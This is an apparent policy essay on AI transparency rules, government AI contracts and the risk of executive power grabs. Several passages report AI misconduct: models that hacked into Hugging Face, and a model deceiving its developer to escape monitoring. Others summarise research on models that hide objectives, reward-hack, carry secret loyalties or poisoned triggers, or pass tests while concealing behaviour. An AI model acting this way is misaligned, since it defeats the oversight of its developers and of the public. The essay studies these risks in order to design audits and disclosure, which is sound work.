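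Outsiders struggle to know that limit because developers can use a model within their own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, a practice called internal deployment. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that OpenAI's models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the rules, because companies had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

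### Four sets of rules

California, New York, the European Union and the White House have each set out what developers of the most advanced models should tell governments or the public.

| Rule | What developers provide, and to whom | How soon | Maximum penalty | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. To the state's Office of Emergency Services: serious incidents and summaries of internal-use risks | Model report by the day of release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | Covered, but confidentially |
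| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same, with confidential reports going to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Covered much as in California |
| EU AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | To the European Commission: notice of the largest models, safety documents and serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching a computing threshold; incidents within two to 15 days under the code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly covered |
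| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | To federal agencies: access to the model itself | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | None, because taking part is voluntary | No duty |

California's SB 53 requires the most public disclosure. A large developer's report on a new model must include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's rules, under which developers report directly to regulators. Developers can redact the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

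California and the EU differ far more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to California State Assembly analysts. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $300 million for breaking the EU's rules, 300 times the maximum for one violation in California.

None of these rules directly addresses power grabs. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass-casualty weapons, serious crimes, such as cyberattacks, that an AI system commits with little human oversight, and loss of control over a model. The harm must also include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that could write a leader's propaganda or plan the capture of an election commission might fall below that threshold. The EU's code comes closer, because it lists large-scale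 harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. The American order covers only cyber capabilities.

SB 53 also excludes risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". An executive power grab is unlawful by definition, but the developer would have to judge it unlawful while the president's lawyers insisted otherwise.

The incident rules have a similar gap. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control count as a critical safety incident only if somebody is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another company but injures nobody. Axios concluded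 that state laws did not cover the Hugging Face incident. The public learned of it because OpenAI confirmed it.

### Models that stay inside the company

California has the clearest rule on internal deployment, but it is weaker than the one legislators first considered. Amendments removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Large developers now send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, on a schedule they may propose. The summaries are confidential, according to the bill text hosted by the law firm Sidley. Incident reports must also state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model.

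If a developer starts using a new model the day after it files a quarterly summary, the state might not learn of the model for three months, and the public might not learn of it until release. The next summary would cover catastrophic risks and might not describe abilities that matter in politics. The California emergency official whose office receives it has no authority over the president, but the president cannot dismiss that official, which makes the office one of the few recipients of such information outside the federal executive.

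Most duties under the EU's AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. A company that kept a model for its own staff could argue that most of the rules did not apply. But a developer must notify the European Commission earlier, once it knows that training will exceed the computing threshold. The Commission may therefore learn of a powerful model long before its release, though the amount of computing is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities.

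The American order lets developers ask the government to classify a model still under development but does not require them to. Its access period is the 30 days before a planned release, so a model that its developer never intends to release could stay outside the process permanently.

### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not settled on a replacement for this patchwork. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft for comment, without formally introducing it. The draft would require companies that develop frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year to publish risk frameworks, disclose capabilities and safeguards, and report incidents to regulators, according to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). It would also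 require independent checks on compliance and protections for employees who report problems.

The draft's prospects looked poor from the start. The House Democrats' AI commission said it did not support the draft in its current form, and Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, suggested that the draft might do too little to protect innovation. Akin noted that the Senate had no comparable proposal and that little time remained. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

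The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. One national rule is easier for companies to follow, and a stronger one could cover capabilities that California's law leaves out. But if the draft displaced the reporting duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, California and New York officials would lose information that federal officials would still receive. The draft would put a Commerce Department centre in charge of standards and of overseeing outside auditors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the department's AI testing centre, supposedly an independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If Congress wants this centre to check the executive as well as the companies, it will have to protect the centre from the president.

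A narrower bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission write rules on what companies must publicly disclose about how they train and test the largest models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) quotes the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, Don Beyer, saying that companies should not have to give away their "secret sauce". Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the commission, thought companies might be wary of letting it write the rules because critics say it has become politicised. A politicised agency could also write weak rules for companies that please the president and strict ones for companies that don't.

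The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". In October 2026 it nevertheless proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This ability matters a great deal for concentrated power because a company whose models speed up its own research could pull away from its competitors without releasing anything.

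### When only the executive knows

Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model can break into most government networks. As long as the company tells nobody, the president and the legislature are equally ignorant. If it tells only the president's officials, they can start repairing the networks, which protects the public. But they also learn that the legislature's computers are vulnerable, and they can ask the company for the model. The legislature still doesn't know that its computers are vulnerable or that the model exists.

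In this way, a rule meant to make a company accountable can increase the executive's advantage over the other branches. The advantage grows if officials can also delay the model's release, because they and the partners they select may have exclusive access in the meantime. This can happen even if every official involved believes they are only protecting the country.

The executive nonetheless needs to know about capabilities, often before anyone else, because a legislature cannot repair a power station's software. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The danger comes from telling only the executive, and from letting it decide when anyone else finds out.

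### The confidential White House process

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government early access under nondisclosure terms and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model before general release. The order does not require anyone to report the results to Congress, the courts or the public.

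It also says that it does not authorise a licensing system. Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this left the process voluntary "in name only", since other companies could see what might happen to them. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and told the government who was in it. OpenAI launched the model generally on 9 July. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

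In August the White House showed companies the finished framework for these reviews but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies outside the process, foreign allies and researchers had to guess at its contents. Companies in the process could not scan or photograph the document, and one source told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

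The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuses the Democratic National Committee the same status, and keeps both decisions secret. There is no evidence that this has happened, and 13 days of early access would rarely decide an election. A longer delay in the middle of a campaign could matter more, and under the present arrangement the excluded party might not know it had grounds to sue.

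The same think tank accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. Its strongest criticism is about who can check the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is much easier to justify for the cyber tests than for the list of trusted partners, officials' criteria for choosing them, or the number of models officials have held back. If the tests were public, developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn what the government fears. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA's reviews go further than the public knew.

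In September, six companies signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Duball described it as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The audits could produce the information that legislators lack, but legislators still have no right to see it under a commitment that is only morally binding.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

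The December 2026 encryption warnings are a harder case, because the government had better reasons for secrecy. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

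According to VandeHei, in private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the federal testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

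*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of piecemeal public disclosure, with seemingly mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat to encryption was. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, but independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. Two days later the NSA urged organisations to upgrade quickly, saying AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. On 5 December the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm the public.

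The companies were sensible to tell the government first. If they had announced the weaknesses publicly in the summer, every hostile intelligence service would have learned of them before anyone had prepared to replace the vulnerable systems. The flaws they found were in mathematics that banks, governments and ordinary people already rely on, so the companies could not simply withdraw a product. Cooperation also led to a warning within months, and VandeHei called the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking".

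However, for those months an agency whose work includes breaking codes had this knowledge. Journalists, judges and opposition politicians also depend on encryption, and a government is more likely than any of them to have the computing power to turn a theoretical weakness into a practical attack. Nothing suggests that the administration tried this. But the companies' statement does not mention briefing Congress, and if officials did brief the intelligence committees privately, the members could not have warned anyone.

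Two companies made the discoveries separately, so neither had the knowledge to itself. But competition between them did not help here, because both reported to the same government, which then knew what each had found. Competition can keep one company from getting far ahead of the others and still leave the executive knowing far more than the legislature.

A better procedure would have kept the early warning but removed the executive's control over the publication date. When the companies reported the weaknesses, the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees could have received a short statement of how serious the problem was, which agencies knew, and what the government had asked the companies to do. A final publication date, extendable only with those leaders' agreement, would have prevented indefinite secrecy. Security researchers often set a similar deadline when they report a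 flaw to a software maker.

### A public test in Britain

On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack a well-defended computer network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, and that Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) states that the testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.

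Anyone responsible for a court's or a newspaper's network could read this and act on it. Potential attackers could learn from it that the model was capable, but it did not reveal a weakness in any real organisation's system. That partly explains why Britain could be more open about this test than the United States was about encryption. Naming a flawed algorithm would help a rival's mathematicians find the flaw, whereas a test result can help defenders without including the method.

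The contrast also favours Britain less than it first appears. The institute belongs to a government department, and a future minister could stop it from publishing. The test came after release. Axios had mentioned OpenAI's release of an Astra model in early September, almost three months earlier. A published test of a released model helps defenders catch up with abilities customers can already buy, but it reveals little about a stronger model that only the developer and a few officials can use.

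### What wider disclosure would cost

Publishing everything about a new model's abilities would help people who want to misuse it. A detailed account of a successful cyberattack or a weapons test could serve as instructions. Even without instructions, knowing that a solution exists could help rival states, because their researchers would search for it more confidently. Anthropic and OpenAI, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, respond that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This weakens the case for pausing research, but it does not justify publishing a working method before defenders have replaced the vulnerable systems.

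Trade secrets deserve some protection, because a company that had to publish its training methods would lose part of the reward for developing them. Some analysts also worry that more disclosure would simply produce more lawsuits. But opponents of a power grab need to know only roughly how good a model is at hacking, whether its safeguards work, and who has access to it, not how engineers gave it those hacking skills.

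Tiered disclosure can supply this with much less risk. Only independent evaluators would see the sensitive details. Legislators from all the major parties would get the results and a list of who has access, and the public would get a summary like the one Britain published. In the encryption case, staff at three companies and at least two federal bodies already knew about the progress, so briefing a handful of legislators would have raised the risk of a leak, but not by much.

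The evaluators would have to be independent of both the company and the president. A company that selects and pays its own auditors may choose lenient ones, and the federal testing centre's reported informal link to the White House is an example of possible dependence on the president. The permanent congressional staff that Deeks suggests could help with both problems if they had a legal right to test the models companies use internally, though companies would reasonably insist on strict security.

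### A fast-growing lead

Disclosure has to come early enough for opponents of a power grab to respond, and the faster a lead in AI capabilities grows, the less time they have. Suppose a president's allies have access to an AI model that is somewhat better than anything available to others, and that opponents could no longer resist once this lead was eight times as large. If the lead doubles every d months, it reaches that size after three doublings, so opponents have 3d months from the start.

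Assume, again with invented figures, that they need four months to pass a law or win a court order, and that a quarterly report reaches them up to three months after the lead begins. They then need seven months in the worst case:

3d > 3 + 4, so d > 2⅓ months

If the lead doubles every six months, they have 18 months to complete a response that takes four, so the quarterly report is good enough. If it doubles every two months, they have six months, and the quarterly report can come too late, but immediate reporting would leave two months to spare. If it doubles every month, they have three months, so even disclosure on the first day would be too late. Only restrictions in place before the lead began could help in that case.

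Nobody knows how to measure such a lead in a single number, and real leads may shrink as well as grow. Competitors copy ideas, hire each other's staff and make the same discoveries, as the encryption case showed. But a developer whose models do much of its research could improve them faster than outsiders expect. A government that kept the best models for itself would also face less competition than a company does.

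Calendar deadlines are therefore a poor fit for internal deployment. A law could instead require a report within days when a model passes a set test of hacking, persuasion or AI research, or when the developer first uses it to build its successor. The proposal on disclosing AI's role in developing new models is also valuable because it could give early warning that progress is speeding up, before the resulting models exist. Legislators would have to receive that warning as soon as the White House did.

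## Government contracts and the instructions given to AI models

Legislators may know how well a model can break into computer networks but not whether it would do so on the president's orders. They could find out from the supplier's contract, which sets out what officials may use the model for and who may change its safeguards, and from the model specification, which states how the model should behave and whose instructions take priority.

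### What these documents reveal

Unlike a register entry, the contract in the tax authority example might show that the supplier forbids using the system against political opponents, or that it dropped this restriction at the agency's request. It might also specify who can edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work) and whether the supplier can see what officials ask the system. The specification should show what the system does when a presidential aide's instruction conflicts with the law.

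A lawsuit by Anthropic revealed how much government arrangements can differ from commercial ones. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections in the commercial version of Claude, the company's AI model: its training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, the monitoring software scores each prompt for risk but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy is looser, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

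There can be good reasons to give government models looser rules. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But anyone who judged Claude Gov by the public product's safeguards would overestimate the limits on how officials can use it.

Specifications cover unlawful orders in more detail. O'Keefe (2026) explains in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that they combine absolute rules, such as a ban on serious help with weapons of mass destruction, with broader guidance on character and judgement. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. However,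 the constitution covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it, so readers cannot assume that the same rule applies to a government version.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for defence work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

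That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Starting in December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

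The disagreement became public in stages. In January Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and news reports based on unnamed sources described the two positions. At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

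On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

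Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had based its designation on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under one of the statutes, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other statute. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a contained financial risk to one company mattered less than the harm of having courts manage military AI purchases during a war.

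The courts' later rulings also conflict. On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, so the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

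### The arguments on each side

Anthropic's objections were partly technical. It believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended when used for domestic surveillance. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei said the limits came from knowing how the models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

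The government argued mainly on democratic grounds. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he did not accept that it may become embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits, which an army could hardly do in the middle of an attack.

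The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's moral and political judgements. That would make the model secretly loyal to its supplier. Lin found no evidence to support this concern. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The D.C. Circuit's majority nevertheless thought the department "reasonably feared" manipulation (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

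Anthropic cannot switch Claude off during a battle because it lacks access to the model. It could still build something into the next model before delivery, a concern that only testing or an audit can address. Citizens who wonder whether a government's AI would obey an unlawful presidential order face the same difficulty, since they cannot inspect the model either.

### What publicity achieved and what it cost

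Publicity brought other people into the dispute, though it did not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban, and it published part of the wording. A few days later, after public criticism, it added a more explicit limit on domestic surveillance. The lawsuits also put emails, usage rules and monitoring arrangements on the public record, where members of Congress could read them without asking the executive.

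Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had moved to stop using Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage.

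Lin's account of the government's motive should worry anyone who expects suppliers to expose abuses voluntarily. Private negotiations were respectful, and nobody raised a supply chain designation until the disagreement reached the press. She inferred that the government was punishing Anthropic for going public, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal afterwards. The Pentagon even cited an unnamed Anthropic executive's question about how the military had used Claude in one operation, although Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to that use. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that they should object in private or say nothing. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic makes a similar point in its request for a rehearing, warning that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

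A legal duty to publish contract terms would reduce this risk, because the government could not single out one company for disclosing what every company had to disclose. The public would also learn what terms the less vocal suppliers had accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Unless those companies publish their contracts, voters cannot tell whether they negotiated safeguards quietly or asked for none.

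Publishing a contract would reveal only what the government is allowed to do. In most cases, neither Anthropic nor the public knows how the Pentagon used Claude.

### Who decides what is lawful

An "any lawful use" clause lets a government use an AI system for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. A reasonable argument for the clause is that legislatures make laws in public and voters can replace the legislators, while a company can change its usage policy whenever it likes. Another is that a government that buys a lorry does not need the manufacturer's permission to decide where to drive it.

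O'Keefe asks what these provisions allow and who decides. The executive's own lawyers usually decide first, and a court may not consider the matter for years. For example, government lawyers defended the NSA's telephone records programme for years before an appeals court rejected their reading of the statute, so a supplier bound by such a clause in 2010 would have had little ground to refuse to help with it.

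Backsliding is a harder problem, because many of its steps may be lawful. O'Keefe imagines an AI system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, mortgage applications and other information the government already holds legally. It looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of offences that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could examine its opponents closely and ignore its allies, and the defendants would struggle to prove selective prosecution.

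A contract clause that permits any lawful use would not authorise a self-coup, because a self-coup is unlawful. But it would take away the supplier's right to object earlier, while the president's lawyers can still offer a plausible justification. A contract could reduce this danger by requiring a written legal opinion for specified domestic uses and by letting the supplier suspend a service if a court finds the use illegal. Publishing those terms would let legislators see who had the final say over disputed uses.

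### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has written its own AI contract clause. The first draft, from March 2026, would have required suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. GSA revised the draft after industry objected. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major concerns, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

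GSA issued the clause around the start of October as a deviation, which lets an agency depart from the usual procurement regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026).

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that the clause combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. This is useful because a deployed Claude model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. The switch is therefore when a system's priorities could change, and an agency with early access could check whether the successor still refuses unlawful orders.

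But the agency works for the president, and if its leaders wanted a more obedient system, they would count fewer refusals as an improvement. The notice and the test results would restrain an executive much more if the clause also required that Congress or an independent auditor receive them before the switch.

### Publishing specifications for government models

Forethought recommends that developers include rules against AI systems helping with coups in both their specifications and their government contracts. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law. Systems that do AI research would also have to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. Governments could make these rules a condition of purchase.

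Forethought's proposal to disclose specifications, with redactions where necessary, could cover the versions that governments use. The public part would state whether the president's instructions outrank a court order, what the system does with an order it judges unlawful, and who can change the system prompt. Suppliers could withhold tactics, intelligence sources and the exact conditions under which a weapon fires. Agencies can already ask for some of this material. President Trump's July 2025 order on ideological bias in AI lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing a model's system prompt, specification or evaluations. These disclosures go to the government as customer, so the order does little to help anyone trying to restrain the government.

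The system prompt belongs in the disclosure because a few sentences in it can change how a model behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started publishing its prompts. Users spotted the problem quickly because Grok was answering them in public. If someone made a similar change to a classified system's prompt, only the officials who used the system could notice.

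Publishing a specification lets people who want to trick the model study its rules for gaps, and the supplier may lose some commercial advantage. A specification may also be too vague to settle the cases that matter. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports more than 70,000 scenarios in which 12 leading models, forced to choose between competing principles, gave significantly different responses. O'Keefe adds that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. He therefore thinks Congress should judge important systems individually before deployment, as the Senate judges nominees. Even a vague specification is worth reading, because legislators can ask the supplier why it doesn't answer an obvious question.

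### Checking whether the model follows its specification

A published specification describes how the supplier intended the model to behave, or claims to have intended it to behave. Testers can check whether a model puts the courts above the president by giving it realistic unlawful orders and recording what it does. Secret loyalty is harder to find, because the model may behave perfectly whenever the situation looks like a test.

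Forethought recommends that auditors examine the model, its training data and the code used to train it. Auditors can test the model in many situations to see whether its answers consistently favour one person. They can also study its internal activity for signs of aims that its answers do not reveal. They can search the training data for examples that reward such favouritism, and check the code for signs that someone added examples or changed how training scored answers.

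Experiments give some idea of how well this works. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

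In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) later gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the aim in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to secret loyalty. It consists of 56 models, each of which hides one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not admit to it when asked. AI auditors found it harder to detect the behaviour in models that learned it from example conversations than in those that learned it from invented documents. Training the models further not to confess made detection even harder.

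Searching the training data also has limits, because it may take very little data to plant a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) needed only about 250 documents to plant a trigger phrase in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The phrase made the models produce gibberish, which is a much simpler behaviour than loyalty to a politician.

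A short calculation shows how little a clean result may prove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that an audit would find it 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.06

The audit has reduced the risk from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. An audit that caught 90 per cent of secret loyalties would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Detection rates could be lower in practice than in these experiments, where the auditors knew there was something to find. A loyalty that becomes active only after a particular phrase or event could also escape any test that does not include that trigger.

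Contracts should therefore include access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model by giving it prompts that mimic real applications and comparing its behaviour with baselines. This resembles the method used by the team that failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it suggests that a government worried about manipulation should ask for more than the right to prompt the model. This access would serve the public better in the hands of an auditor independent of both the supplier and the president.

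### Models without a supplier

All these contractual safeguards depend on a company supplying the model. A government can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own computers.

DOGE, the Trump administration's efficiency office, appears to have done this when it used Meta's Llama 2 on replies to the deferred resignation offer. WIRED reported that DOGE staff at the federal personnel office used the model, released in 2023, to count how many employees had accepted. The model seems to have run locally, so DOGE probably did not send the replies over the internet to Meta or anyone else. It was unclear whether DOGE also used Llama 2 on the later emails about employees' accomplishments.

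Counting resignations is harmless, and running the model locally protected employees' privacy. But DOGE could have used the same arrangement to score the replies for political loyalty without any outside company seeing the request. Meta could not have enforced its licence's rules for acceptable use without knowing what DOGE was doing, and it had no way to switch off a copy of the model on a government computer.

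The safeguards inside an open-weight model are also easy to remove. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports that less than $200 of extra training reduced the largest Llama 2 model's refusals of harmful requests to about 1 per cent. A government could do this privately, and Meta's published documents would then describe a model that the government was no longer using.

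Open weights also have advantages for oversight. Independent researchers can examine the original model without the developer's permission, and no supplier can threaten to withdraw it in a crisis. If an agency also disclosed its changes, auditors could compare the altered model with the original and test what the extra training had done. The duty to disclose would have to bind the agency itself, which would need to preserve the altered model, the examples used to retrain it and the system prompt, and hand them to an auditor whom the president cannot dismiss.

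## Records and logs of official AI use

Contracts and specifications set limits on an AI system before officials use it. If an official later gives the system an unlawful instruction, investigators need a record of who gave it, which system received it and what the system did.

People who carry out orders can testify about them. Investigators in Seoul could question the commanders whom President Yoon had told to clear the National Assembly. If AI agents had received those orders instead, the main evidence might have been a computer file under the government's control.

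In the tax authority example, suppose investigators find that the AI system has been selecting opposition donors. An aide may have ordered it, an engineer may have entered the wrong setting, or the model may have learned the pattern from old cases. The list of names could look the same in all three cases, so without a record, a court could not tell whether it was dealing with an abuse of power, a mistake or a badly tested product.

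### What American records law covers

Congress wrote its main records laws long before chatbots existed, but it defined records broadly enough to include many AI prompts and outputs. Which law applies depends on where the official works.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 applies to material, including electronic records, that the president, the vice president and their staff create or receive in the course of their official duties (*American Historical Association v. Trump*, US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). These records belong to the United States, but the act excludes purely private material. A president's question to a chatbot about a military operation fits this definition fairly easily, and so does the reply. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) says only that some of a presidential AI system's prompts, outputs and training data may be covered.

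A 2014 amendment bars officials from using unofficial messaging accounts for government business unless they preserve the conversation. Congress had messages between people in mind, so the rule may not cover a chat with an AI system on a private account, though the general duty to preserve records still would.

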